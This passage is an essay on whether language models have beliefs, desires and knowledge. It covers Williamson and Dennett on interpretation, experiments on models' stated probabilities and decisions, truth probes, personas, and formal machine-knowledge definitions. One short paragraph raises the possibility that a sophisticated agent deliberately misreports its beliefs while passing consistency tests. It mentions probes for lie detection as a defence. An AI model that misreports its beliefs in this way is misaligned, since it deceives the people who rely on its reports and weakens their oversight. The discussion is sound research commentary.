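McGlynn argues that knowledge maximisation also fails in some cases. Jane is taking part in a trial of a drug that she knows causes hallucinations. She seems to see several people in her cubicle, but only one of them, Helen, is real. Jane happens to concentrate on Helen and correctly judges that she is freckled and has green eyes. Jane doesn't know these things, because she could just as easily have been looking at a hallucination. Jane's "she" still refers to Helen, but interpreting it that way credits Jane with no more knowledge than any other interpretation does. In this case, the rule about true belief gives the right answer.

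Williamson's reply to a similar objection suggests that a connection can fix reference if it *could* provide knowledge, even when it doesn't. Seeing Helen would have given Jane knowledge if Jane hadn't taken the drug. McGlynn can't find a counterexample to this weaker principle, but he thinks it shows too little to vindicate the knowledge-first approach. The principle still helps explain why seeing a woman connects a thought to her and making someone's glasses doesn't, though it is no longer a rule for maximising anything.

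Counting what a speaker knows can pick the wrong referent even when the speaker knows a lot. *Fixing Reference by Maximising Knowledge* adapts a case from Kripke in which a speaker meets a butcher called Jones at a market. The next day he sees Smith raking leaves and mistakes him for Jones, so he accepts both "Jones is raking leaves" and "This guy is Jones". In a simple version, he accepts eight sentences. Four of them express things he knows if "Jones" refers to Jones, and six do if it refers to Smith, because he can see what Smith is doing. The rule therefore picks Smith, although the name refers to Jones.

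Counting each known fact only once reverses the result: four against two. But this advantage disappears if the speaker has another way of referring to Jones, such as "that guy", because he can then express everything he knows about Jones without using the name. Maximising true belief leads to the same problems. It seems that an interpreter has to look at where each judgement came from, which she can't learn by counting either truths or pieces of knowledge. Williamson does something like this when he considers a version of the story in which Emanuel also knows Elsie well. He replies that Emanuel's judgements still don't express his knowledge of her, because he didn't base them on it.

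### Interpreting a machine's output

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) apply this kind of externalism to computer systems, such as bank software that labels a loan applicant "high risk". They think existing theories of meaning are too closely modelled on human speakers to explain what such a label is about. For example, if the label meant whatever would maximise the software's own knowledge, we would first have to decide whether software can know anything. They propose instead, in Lederman and Mahowald's summary, that the meaning of newly generated text depends on what a reader could come to know from it.

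This avoids the question about the software's knowledge, but it seems open to an objection like the one about Elsie. Suppose the label is a poor guide to whether applicants will repay but, by coincidence, an excellent guide to whether they have recently moved house. The bank's staff could learn more from it if it meant "has recently moved house". Yet it is surely a bad assessment of risk rather than a good report of who has moved. Cappelen and Dever also use Kripke's idea that a word's reference depends on its history, which gives a better answer here. The bank's engineers introduced the label for applicants who were likely to default, so it is still about the risk of default, despite the coincidence.

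### A stance that starts from knowledge

Dennett wrote that exposure to something is normally enough for "knowing (or having true beliefs)" about it, as if the two were interchangeable. An interpreter who thinks the difference matters could change his procedure as follows.

1. Start with the truths that matter to the system, and treat it as knowing all of them.
2. Subtract whatever it is cut off from, because it hasn't perceived it, heard about it or been able to work it out, or because it has forgotten.
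3. Add beliefs that aren't knowledge only where its history or behaviour requires them.
4. Assign goals as Dennett does, and predict.
5. If the prediction fails, look first for something else that it is cut off from, and only then for another mistake.

Williamson describes mindreading in much this way, as working down from a subject who knows everything relevant, which applies the shared-world default to interpretation. Suppose Nadia put her passport in a drawer upstairs, and her husband has since secretly packed it in the suitcase. An observer begins by treating Nadia as knowing that it is in the suitcase, then subtracts this knowledge because she didn't see her husband pack it. If the observer stopped there, he would expect her to search the house or ask somebody. But she has no reason to think that anyone moved the passport, so he adds the false belief that it is in the drawer. Although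 he started from knowledge, he needs to attribute this belief to predict that she will go upstairs and open the drawer.

The third step has to allow for true beliefs as well as false ones. The burglar has heard that there is a diamond under the bed. The only diamond is in a drawer, so he is wrong about its location but right that there is a diamond in the house. If the observer only subtracted his own knowledge, he could not explain why the burglar broke in.

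The saving that Williamson emphasises is a saving over starting from a blank slate, which Dennett never recommended. Suppose that 100 facts matter to an agent, who is cut off from 8 of them and has false beliefs about 3 of those 8. An observer who started from a blank slate would have to make 95 entries, for 92 truths and 3 mistakes. One who started from knowledge would make only 11, for 8 gaps and 3 mistakes. Dennett's rule also assigns all the available truths at once, so he would need to note the same 11 exceptions.

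If the agent were cut off from 95 of the facts, starting from a blank slate could take less work. But a single gap in an agent's information often covers many facts. An observer can note that a model instance has had access only to its training text and the text in its context, without listing everything it has missed.

Starting from knowledge also suits cases where the system has information that the observer lacks. If an assistant has read a contract that its user hasn't opened, the user can predict that it will answer questions about the deadline correctly, even though she can't list its beliefs. Dennett's rule lets her say that it believes whatever relevant truths the contract made available. This is nearly equivalent, but only because that description already identifies the assistant's beliefs by what it was in a position to know.

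The knowledge-based stance also distinguishes a burglar who knows about the diamond from one who is right by luck, a difference that Dennett's rule can miss. This distinction gives a reason to expect the first burglar to search for longer. Dennett could make the same forecast by adding the second burglar's false belief that the diamond is under the bed. This requires attributing one more belief, but it also helps the observer predict when that burglar is likely to give up.

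The main drawback of starting from knowledge is that the interpreter must already understand what puts a system in a position to know something. Dennett hoped to explain what it is to have beliefs by describing a method of prediction and its success. Williamson, as McGlynn notes, isn't trying to explain states of mind in non-mental terms, so he can accept this drawback. But it makes his method little help with the thermostat. The thermostat is well placed to register the temperature of a room, so an interpreter who starts by treating it as a knower will credit it with knowledge as easily as Dennett credited it with belief.

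## Tests for beliefs and desires in language models

For an interpretationist, a language model has beliefs if attributing beliefs to it predicts its behaviour well enough. There was little evidence about this in 2022, when the computer scientist Murray Shanahan wrote "Talking about Large Language Models". He argued that a bare language model doesn't really know anything, because fundamentally it only predicts which words come next.

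Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, replied that this confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, and as a by-product people keep track of the truth about many things. A model might likewise keep track of what is true because this helps it predict text. Their reply shows that Shanahan's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, though it could still be true.

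Models have also changed, and there is now much more behaviour to test. In 2024 Herrmann and Levinstein could still write that language models don't plan far ahead and have no robust way of changing the world. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, describe models that use search engines, work in coding environments and send emails.

### One number behind sixteen answers

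Smolin and Wilder gave models three kinds of problem, with 500 cases of each. In the first, the model read a patient's profile from a US health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a transcript from a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out who among them is secretly a werewolf, and judged whether a particular player was one. In the third, it read about a social-science experiment and judged whether one group's average result would be higher than the other's.

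The model answered 16 questions about each case. Three asked how likely the event was, first as a number between 0 and 1, then on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and then as a choice among five ranges. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

If the model acts as if it had a degree of belief about the patient, a single hidden number *z* between 0 and 1 should lie behind all 16 answers. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, Smolin and Wilder assumed that

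logit Pr(*a*ⱼ = 1 given *z*) = αⱼ + βⱼ × logit(*z*)

Here *a*ⱼ = 1 means the model decides "yes", and logit(*p*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Each question has its own αⱼ and βⱼ, which are the same for every patient. Since βⱼ must be positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. The model is equally likely to decide either way when logit(*z*) = −αⱼ ÷ βⱼ, and this value of *z* is its *decision threshold*.

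Suppose the threshold for screening is 0.2. If βⱼ is 2, the model recommends screening about 75 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.3 and about 16 per cent of the time when *z* is 0.1. If βⱼ is 10, it almost always recommends screening when *z* is 0.3 and almost never when *z* is 0.1. Stronger models came closer to the pattern for a βⱼ of 10.

Smolin and Wilder estimated the αs and βs from some of the cases and used the rest as a test. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three answers about likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and predicted the answers about likelihood. They measured success partly by the *concordance index*, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For highly capable models it was between 0.8 and 0.95. The predictions also accounted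 for 60 to 90 per cent of the variation in these models' answers (*R*²). Weaker models scored much lower, and across the nine models the scores rose roughly in line with general capability.

Smolin and Wilder found that one hidden number was enough, since the predictions hardly improved when they allowed two or replaced the equation with a more flexible curve. For the best models, the stated probability alone had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Predictive power here is the amount by which concordance exceeds 0.5, so if all the other answers gave a concordance of 0.90, the stated probability alone would give more than 0.86.

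### The same decision in three forms

When Nadia took her umbrella, an observer couldn't tell whether she was fairly confident of rain or just hated getting wet. Smolin and Wilder dealt with this problem by telling the model what was at stake. They did so in three forms that should all lead to the same decision:

- Screen the patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 20 per cent.
- Accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.
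- Decide whether to screen, given that missing a case is 4 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.

A bet that gains *r* points or loses 1 has an expected gain of *z* × *r* − (1 − *z*), which is positive when *z* is greater than 1 ÷ (*r* + 1). For *r* = 4, the threshold is 20 per cent. The costs give the same threshold, because the expected cost is 4*z* without screening and 1 − *z* with it. Smolin and Wilder also used *r* = 2, 9 and 19, which give thresholds of 33.3, 10 and 5 per cent.

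A model with a degree of belief of 0.25 should therefore say yes in all three forms when *r* is 4. Weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision about screening. Smolin and Wilder point out that this could be risk aversion, which people also show. In the strongest models the difference largely disappeared, and their thresholds were close to those in the instructions. For the most capable models, the predictions still accounted for roughly 60 to 80 per cent of the variation when Smolin and Wilder had not used either the form of the question or the subject to fit the equation.

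This is good evidence that strong models behave as if they had degrees of belief, at least about yes-or-no questions that call for a single decision. But a short program that calculated each patient's risk from age and weight and compared it with the threshold would do as well on the kidney cases, and few people would say that it believed anything. To an interpretationist, it matters a great deal that the language models handled three unrelated subjects described in ordinary English, while the program would be useless for Werewolf.

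### When words and actions disagree

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* that models often don't act on the probabilities they state. They took 366 questions about future events from the forecasting site Metaculus, measured how confident seven models were of each event, and then had the models bet on it. A model should bet on an event if it thinks the event is more likely than the market odds imply, and against it if less likely. No model did this more than 79 per cent of the time, and several, including GPT-4o, usually bet against their own stated view. This was not mainly because they misunderstood betting, since all but one chose the right side when the bet was on a fair coin at the wrong odds.

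However, in Pal and colleagues' sample prompts, the model sees the market's probability when it bets but not when it states its confidence. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0.40 and then sees that the market's probability is 0.45. If it adjusts partway towards the market, to 0.43, it should still bet against the event. Such an adjustment can't reverse a bet by itself, but it can bring the two probabilities so close that a small random difference between runs will reverse it.

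Chance isn't the whole explanation, though, because each model tended to bet on the same side when Pal and colleagues changed the payoffs it was supposed to maximise. Something fairly stable guided the bets, and the measurements of confidence didn't capture it. In one method, they had the model answer "T" or "F" without any reasoning and took the probability of each letter as its confidence. They accept that poor measurement may explain some of the inconsistency. The models are also older than the strongest ones that Smolin and Wilder tested.

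Not all studies find a mismatch between what models say and how they act. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to take on contracts for tasks they might fail. Their decisions were approximately rational given the chances of success they had stated.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works out what must be true if a model's stated probability is the belief it acts on, whatever the model wants. One consequence is that the probability must reflect all the relevant information the model has picked up about the case. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30 per cent chance of having a disease, but diagnoses it in only 20 of them. If 12 of those 20 have the disease, and 18 of the other 80, the overall figure is right. But the rate is 60 per cent among the diagnosed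 patients and 22.5 per cent among the rest, so the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

The other consequence is that as the stated probability of illness rises, the model's actions must shift towards those that make more sense if the patient is ill. Yamin and colleagues proved that if a model passes both tests, nobody can distinguish its behaviour in the task from that of a roughly rational agent who holds the stated belief.

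They tested four models on four kinds of diagnosis. In all 16 combinations, the model's actions gave information about the patient that its stated probability did not, though only a little for the stronger models. Taking the model's decisions into account as well as its stated probability could reduce the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of about 5 or 6 per cent for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and about 15 per cent for the weaker Llama 4 Scout. Only one combination clearly failed the other test, which requires actions to move with the stated probability.

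A model can fail the test about information without concealing anything. Suppose it acts on a degree of belief of 0.35 for one patient and 0.25 for another, but states 0.3 for both because it rounds or because its answers vary by chance. Its actions will then reflect a difference between the patients that its stated probabilities omit. Smolin and Wilder's results support this explanation, though Wilder is an author of both papers. When they inferred the degree of belief from all 16 answers instead of one, the decisions of highly capable models added very little information about the truth. A strong model's stated probability therefore seems to be a good but slightly imprecise measure of the belief it acts on.

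### Breaking the laws of probability

Acting on one's beliefs is different from having beliefs that obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model estimates that a patient has a 30 per cent chance of being a smoker, and that the chance of disease is 40 per cent for a smoker and 10 per cent for a non-smoker. These estimates imply a 19 per cent chance of disease overall, since 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.19. If the model answers 30 per cent when asked directly for the overall chance, its answers are inconsistent. Yamin and colleagues found substantial inconsistencies of this kind, and the models that acted most consistently on their stated beliefs did not always give the most consistent probabilities.

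*Bayes' theorem* gives the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If D is the disease and E the evidence, then

P(D given E) = P(E given D) × P(D) ÷ [P(E given D) × P(D) + P(E given not-D) × P(not-D)]

Pal and colleagues gave models some of a patient's measurements, asked whether the patient had diabetes, and then revealed the rest. They compared each model's new confidence with the value Bayes' theorem gives from the model's own earlier estimates. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for a small Llama model to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For most models, the extra information made the answers less accurate.

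Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to take in evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian revisions, while others seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often gave better results than the exact calculation. The researchers think this is because the models' assumptions about the world are inaccurate. Suppose a disease affects 20 per cent of patients, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases. If a model assumes that 10 per cent of healthy people also test positive, Bayes' theorem gives a 69 per cent chance of disease after a positive result. If the true rate of false positives is 30 per cent, the correct figure is 43 per cent. A model that made the same assumption and still answered 45 per cent would be less Bayesian, but closer to the correct figure.

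How researchers ask models about their beliefs also affects the results. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities collected in separate conversations often break the laws of probability, while stronger models are mostly coherent within a single conversation. It also reports that models don't revise their beliefs accurately without reasoning first, which may help explain the poor results from one-letter answers. According to *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025), larger and more capable models update their beliefs more consistently with the theorem. But *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models drift away from it over a long game, both in the beliefs they state and in those researchers infer from their activations.

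These findings are mostly compatible with Smolin and Wilder's. The concordance index measures whether a model's answers rise and fall together from case to case, not whether the numbers fit together exactly. A model can do well on it with inconsistent numbers, just as a badly marked thermometer can still show which of two rooms is warmer. Having beliefs can't require obeying the laws of probability, because people break those laws too. Frank Ramsey came to regard them as a standard of consistency for beliefs, and only someone who has beliefs can fall short of such a standard. It would be much harder to credit a model with beliefs if its answers didn't rise and fall together even within one conversation, after it had a chance to reason. The weakest models in Smolin and Wilder's study came closest to this.

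### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking inside models for beliefs because they thought behaviour gave researchers too little evidence. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, but can't pay a model, and it isn't clear that a model would care about money. However, researchers can read and alter every number inside a model. Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for an internal state to count as belief-like, and a state can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

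1. *Accuracy.* It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
2. *Coherence.* It respects logic and probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it.
3. *Uniformity.* It works in the same way across different subjects.
4. *Use.* The model relies on it in producing its output.

Researchers usually look for beliefs inside a language model by training a probe to tell from the model's activations whether a sentence is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported in 2023 that their probes were highly accurate on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France". But Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the sentences contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, which is close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.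 The probes had detected something that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences but not in negated ones.

Coherence alone isn't enough to identify belief either. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues trained probes without telling them which sentences were true, relying largely on the requirement that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein object that many other features of sentences, such as being what most Westerners believe, are roughly as coherent as truth. They also found that these probes gave unreliable results on sentences reworded with negation.

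The evidence on uniformity has improved. A model's activations for a sentence form a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and researchers can test whether true sentences lie further along some direction than false ones. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that this direction could differ even between affirmative and negative sentences about cities. Friedman and Duede describe later work by Bürger and colleagues that explains this with two directions. One tracks truth in general, including on new subjects, while the other depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negative.

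Marks and Tegmark tested whether a model uses such a direction by altering its activations along it while the model judged whether a statement was true. The model's judgements changed accordingly, so it was using the direction. But it had been asked about truth, and a belief should also guide behaviour when nobody mentions truth. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest a better test, in which a researcher asks a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, and alters its activations so that it treats "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper instead of the umbrella, it was relying on a belief about umbrellas.

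Friedman and Duede doubt that probes can identify beliefs without much more evidence about behaviour. They mainly worry that a probe can't distinguish belief from *acceptance*, which is treating something as true for a practical purpose. A barrister who plans her case around her client's innocence accepts that he is innocent but may not believe it. Acceptance also guides action and has to be fairly coherent, so it could meet Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions as well as belief does. But acceptance changes with the practical stakes, while belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across situations.

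Friedman and Duede support their argument with a case from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in an electric field. Scientists had studied how the fish respond to electrical signals across the whole body. They then watched the fish hunt and learned that prey produces narrow, local signals. When they used signals of that kind in experiments, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. Friedman and Duede think that researchers should similarly observe language models with different prompts, tools and conversational histories before deciding what to look for inside them.

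Smolin and Wilder's experiment already partly separates belief from acceptance. They varied the stakes, with *r* ranging from 2 to 19, and the strongest models' answers fitted a single degree of belief and a threshold that moved as instructed. The answers would not have fitted this pattern if the models had merely accepted that a patient was ill when the stakes made this convenient. The stakes were hypothetical, though, and a model might behave differently when its decision has real consequences.

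Behaviour alone isn't enough either. Yamin and colleagues point out that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Evidence from inside the model might reveal the misreporting, which is one reason researchers interested in lie detection study probes.

### Desires and preferences

The evidence that language models have desires is weaker. Most everyday explanations of action assume that an agent has fairly stable dispositions to act. Goldstein and Levinstein looked for such dispositions in language models and found some promising results in games, but considered the evidence inconclusive. Friedman and Duede report that Goldstein and Levinstein thought researchers had much less behaviour to study in models than in people.

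Another difficulty is that an instruction can change what a model seems to want. If a user asks for an argument in favour of a new airport, and then for one against it, a model will write both. Its apparent aim reverses, though its belief about what the airport would cost can stay the same. Perhaps a more stable desire to do what the user asks explains both, but then we would expect the model to pursue that aim in other circumstances, such as when an easier option is available. Smolin and Wilder's experiment doesn't help much with this, because most of their decision questions told the model what to aim for. For example, the models that chose contracts behaved as if they always preferred more profit to less, but profit was the goal of the task.

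Friedman and Duede describe a broader test that Cappelen and Dever take from the philosopher Schroeder. A system desires something if it meets enough of these conditions: it tends to do what it believes will bring the thing about, believes the thing is good, attends to reasons for having it, and takes pleasure in seeming to get it. Friedman and Duede think researchers could look inside a model for signs of some of these, but would also have to observe its choices across varied situations. Pleasure is the hardest condition to assess, though a system could fail it and still meet enough of the others.

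Another approach is to test whether a model's preferences are coherent. If they form a cycle, no utilities can fit them, since each option's utility would have to be higher than the next one's and the last higher than the first. *Incoherent Values?* reports that an earlier, influential experiment had found surprisingly coherent values in language models, especially in larger ones. Its own test varies the options in small steps. A model's preferences would form a cycle if, for example, it preferred paying for 11 wells to paying for 10, 10 wells to a clinic, and the clinic to 11 wells. The paper found that models' values are still some way from fully coherent.

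Some cycles could be due to chance. If a model always prefers 11 wells to 10 but chooses at random whenever the clinic is one of the options, it will produce this cycle a quarter of the time. Repeating the questions would show that it has no settled preference about the clinic, which is different from having a settled but incoherent one. People's choices can be cyclic too, so a few cycles don't show that a model has no desires. But coherent choices between hypothetical options aren't enough for desire, because a model might rank wells and clinics consistently whenever someone asked and never do anything to get either built.

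There is also some evidence about intentions. Friedman and Duede discuss experiments in which Claude, Anthropic's language model, was writing a rhyming couplet and apparently selected a rhyming word before it reached the end of the line. A second possible word continued to influence the line. Williams took this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its choice as someone with an intention is. Friedman and Duede reply that people often carry out a plan in a way that leaves them a good alternative. For example, someone can firmly intend to catch the six o'clock train and still choose a route to the station that passes the bus stop.

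### Weights, instances and personas

A model that states different probabilities in two conversations is inconsistent only if the same believer is speaking in both. If each instance has its own beliefs, the two instances disagree. Smolin and Wilder tested how far instances with the same weights share their beliefs. They had a model reason about a case five separate times, without asking it for a number, and then sampled five probabilities after each piece of reasoning. They did this for 30 cases in each subject, with two models.

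Typically, about half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, so the reasoning had led different instances to different conclusions about the same patient or player. Smolin and Wilder could also predict an instance's decisions from probabilities stated by another instance that had reasoned separately, but they usually did better with probabilities that followed the same reasoning as the decisions. Instances seem to inherit broadly similar beliefs from the weights and then revise them as they think.

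Smolin and Wilder cite several works on which entity has the beliefs, including David Chalmers's "What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models" (2025) and Pierre Beckmann and Patrick Butlin's "Where Is the Mind?" (2026). The candidates they mention include the weights, the instance, and the model while it takes on a *persona*, a character such as a cautious doctor. The same persona can appear in many instances, and one instance can switch between several personas.

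Suppose many instances of a model play a doctor in 1850 who thinks that bad air causes cholera. If we credit the persona with this belief, we can predict that they will all recommend opening the windows. But if a user tells any of them to drop the role, it will answer that bacteria cause cholera, and we can predict this by crediting the weights with that belief. Smolin and Wilder's method could show which attribution predicts more in a given situation, by measuring whether answers resemble each other more within a persona or within an instance. An interpretationist can attribute beliefs to different entities for different purposes. A representationalist would want to know whether the model stores the doctor's view as something true or only as something the doctor would say.

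How to measure a belief also depends on which entity has it. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, because in studies of people, asking about a belief can change what the person does next. But if the belief belongs to the instance, the instance that states the probability may not have the same belief as the instance that decides. Smolin and Wilder's branching design avoids both problems by making two copies of an instance after it has reasoned about a patient. Researchers can then ask one copy for a probability and the other for a decision, and neither question can affect the answer to the other.

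## Whether machines can know

Most philosophers think that knowledge requires belief, so they would want to settle whether a language model has beliefs before asking what it knows. But by the mid-1980s, computer scientists were already attributing knowledge to quite simple machines, using a definition that doesn't mention belief.

Engineers have a practical reason to describe computers as knowing things. When several computers work together, each has only the information that has reached it, so engineers naturally say things like "once this machine gets the acknowledgement, it knows that the other one is ready". Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* treats communication as a change in what a system knows. Suppose machine A sends machine B the message "start at noon" over a line that sometimes loses messages. If the message arrives, B knows the plan.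 But A doesn't know that B knows it until a reply arrives, and B then doesn't know whether the reply got through. Each further message that arrives adds only one more layer of knowledge about knowledge, so no number of messages gives the machines common knowledge, in which everyone knows the plan, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People seem to get common knowledge from a loudspeaker announcement.

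### What an inner state guarantees

The standard definition appears in a textbook by Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), *Reasoning About Knowledge*. A machine's *inner state* is everything it has stored at a given moment, and a *situation* consists of that inner state together with the state of the machine's surroundings. An engineer first specifies which situations are possible, given how the machine works and what could happen to it. The definition is then:

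A machine in a certain inner state *knows* p if and only if p is true in every possible situation in which the machine is in that state.

Whatever a machine knows in this sense is true, because its actual situation is one of the possible ones.

If a thermostat's readings are always accurate to within half a degree, then when it reads 18, the room is between 17.5 and 18.5 degrees, so the thermostat knows that the room is below 19. Even if the room is at least 18 degrees, the thermostat doesn't know that, because it could also read 18 when the room was at 17.6.

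If the sensor can stick, it could read 18 because it stuck an hour ago, even though the room has since warmed up to 22. The thermostat therefore doesn't know that the room is below 19, even when the sensor is working and the room is at 18. Nothing inside the thermostat or the room is different from the case where the sensor can't stick. The thermostat is in much the same position as the man who looks at a real barn in an area full of painted fronts.

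A second sensor restores the thermostat's knowledge. If at most one sensor can be stuck and both read 18, at least one is working, so the room must be below 19. If one reads 18 and the other 22, the thermostat knows that one is stuck and that the room is below 23, but not which reading is right.

This depends on which situations the engineer counts as possible. Both sensors could stick at once, and if she includes that possibility, the thermostat again doesn't count as knowing. Engineers can state their assumptions openly, such as that at most one part will fail at a time. But the definition doesn't specify which assumptions to make, so it can't settle whether the thermostat *really* knows.

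Rosenschein (1985), in *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics*, contrasted this kind of account with the usual view in artificial intelligence at the time, that a machine knows a fact if it stores a sentence expressing the fact or can derive one from other sentences it stores. A thermostat stores no sentences, so on that view it knows nothing. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, instead defined knowledge by the correlation between a machine's state and the state of its surroundings. They pointed out that knowledge defined this way satisfies S5, a standard logic of knowledge, even if the machine stores no sentences.

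They also used the idea to build machines, known as *situated automata*. *Rosenschein and Kaelbling*, a short guide to their work, explains how the designer describes the machine in a logic of knowledge and software turns the description into a digital machine that fits it. The finished machine contains no symbolic expressions, and designers can prove a limit on its response time.

### Knowing too much

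If p is true in every situation in which the reading is 18, so is anything that follows from p. A machine therefore knows all the logical consequences of what it knows. Mathematical truths hold in every possible situation, so the thermostat also knows that there are infinitely many primes. The definition is more awkward for engineers when a computer stores the product of two very large primes. By the definition, the computer knows the two primes, though it might need centuries to work them out, and a code may be secure only because the computer can't find them in a practical amount of time.

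The definition also implies that machines know what they know. Once the engineer has fixed the possible situations, whether the thermostat knows that the room is below 19 depends only on its inner state. So if it knows this in one situation, it knows it in every situation with the same inner state, and by the definition it knows that it knows. The same reasoning shows that if it doesn't know something, it knows that it doesn't. People are not like this. The citizen who hasn't heard that Lincoln is dead doesn't know that Lincoln is President, and doesn't realise it.

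In *Knowledge and its Limits*, Williamson argues that people can also know something without knowing that they know it. He imagines a man looking at a distant tree and wondering how tall it is. Suppose it is 500 inches tall. The man can't judge heights to the inch, so if the tree were one inch taller than some height, he wouldn't know that it wasn't exactly that height. He is aware of this limit on his eyesight. If knowing always brought knowledge that one knows, he could then reason as follows, for any number n:

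1. He knows that the tree isn't n inches tall.
2. So he knows that he knows this.
3. He also knows that if the tree were n + 1 inches tall, he wouldn't know that it isn't n inches tall.
4. So he can work out, and thereby know, that the tree isn't n + 1 inches tall.

He certainly knows that the tree isn't 0 inches tall. After 500 rounds of this reasoning, he would know that it isn't 500 inches tall, which is impossible because the tree is 500 inches tall. Williamson rejects the second step.

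The thermostat avoids the problem at the third step. If the room is at exactly 17.5 degrees and the reading is 18, the thermostat knows that the room isn't at 17.4, because the definition draws a sharp line at an error of half a degree. Real sensors have no such line, since a sensor that can be off by 0.5 degrees can also be off by 0.51.

A different definition would count only situations that are close enough to the actual one, for example those in which the temperature is within half a degree of what it is now. If the room is at 18.2, these situations go up to 18.7, so the thermostat knows that the room is below 19. But if the room were at 18.7, the close situations would go up to 19.2, and the thermostat wouldn't know that. So at 18.2 it knows that the room is below 19 without knowing that it knows. This definition seems a better model of knowledge in people, and it still doesn't mention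 belief.

Neither definition gives sensible results for a language model. Under both, it knows every theorem of mathematics, including those it gets wrong. Under the original definition, it also knows hardly any geography, because its weights stay the same when the facts change and could have come from forged text. An engineer could exclude such situations by assumption, as she did with two stuck sensors, but she has little basis for choosing which ones, because she didn't design the weights by hand and can't list in advance the ways they might mislead. Arguments about whether language models know anything therefore usually start from the models' answers.

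### From right answers to knowledge

Cappelen and Dever argue that ChatGPT knows things, in three steps:

1. ChatGPT reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions about, say, France.
2. Anything that does this knows things about France.
3. Anything that knows things also believes them.

They offer the second and third steps as reasonable inferences rather than definitions, and think only strong contrary evidence should overturn either one. The argument is unusual in reaching belief last, as something a knower must have. Most work on models, including Smolin and Wilder's, looks for belief first.

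Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, find a short argument of this kind too simple. People learn about the world from dictionaries, but a dictionary doesn't know anything. They can also learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed, and the snow doesn't know that either. Getting correct answers from a model might show only that it carries information. (By the definition from computer science, the snow does know that a deer has passed, if nothing else could have left those tracks. This is a good reason to read that definition as one of carrying information.)

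Cappelen and Dever could reply that neither snow nor a dictionary answers questions. A reader has to find the right dictionary entry and apply it, whereas ChatGPT responds to whatever the user asks and can accept a correction. This difference is real but not quite enough, because Block's imaginary machine, which has a stored reply for every conversation, would also respond to whatever the user asked. The second step is therefore best read as Cappelen and Dever intend it, as a reasonable guide for systems that we have no reason to think rely on stored replies.

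In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Shanahan gave a reason for scepticism separate from his point about predicting words. He argued that a bare language model has no notion of truth or falsehood because it cannot use these concepts in anything like the way people do. He may be right, but knowing something doesn't seem to require a concept of truth. Cappelen and Dever mention a dog that knows where its food bowl is, and the dog has presumably never thought about truth.

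Another sceptical argument is that a model can't look at anything, so it has no evidence, and therefore no justification or knowledge. But if a user tells ChatGPT the colour of his car and later asks what colour it is, ChatGPT's evidence is clearly what he told it. Its evidence that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia is harder to identify. Cappelen and Dever reject the obvious suggestion that it read this in its training text, because the model didn't yet understand English during training. Models also know things that were not in the text and reject things that were.

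They suggest instead that a model's inclination to continue a text in a certain way can itself be evidence that the continuation is true. They compare this with a speaker's feeling that a sentence sounds grammatical, which is also the product of long exposure to language. The comparison is less helpful than it looks, because English speakers' feelings are a good guide to grammar only since what is grammatical in English depends on what they find acceptable, whereas the capital of Mongolia doesn't depend on anyone's inclination to write "Ulaanbaatar". If a model's inclination is evidence about Mongolia, that must be because training tends to produce inclinations towards true sentences, and whether it does is a question about reliability.

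### Whether truth is the standard

Hofweber and colleagues think a model might have no beliefs even if it carries information and represents the world. A belief is defective if it is false, unlike something merely imagined. Engineers first train a model by adjusting its weights to predict text, so its inner states work as they should if they help with prediction. If a false but simpler picture of the world led to better predictions, that picture would not be defective by this standard. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this first stage of training has no beliefs, even if its picture of the world happens to be accurate.

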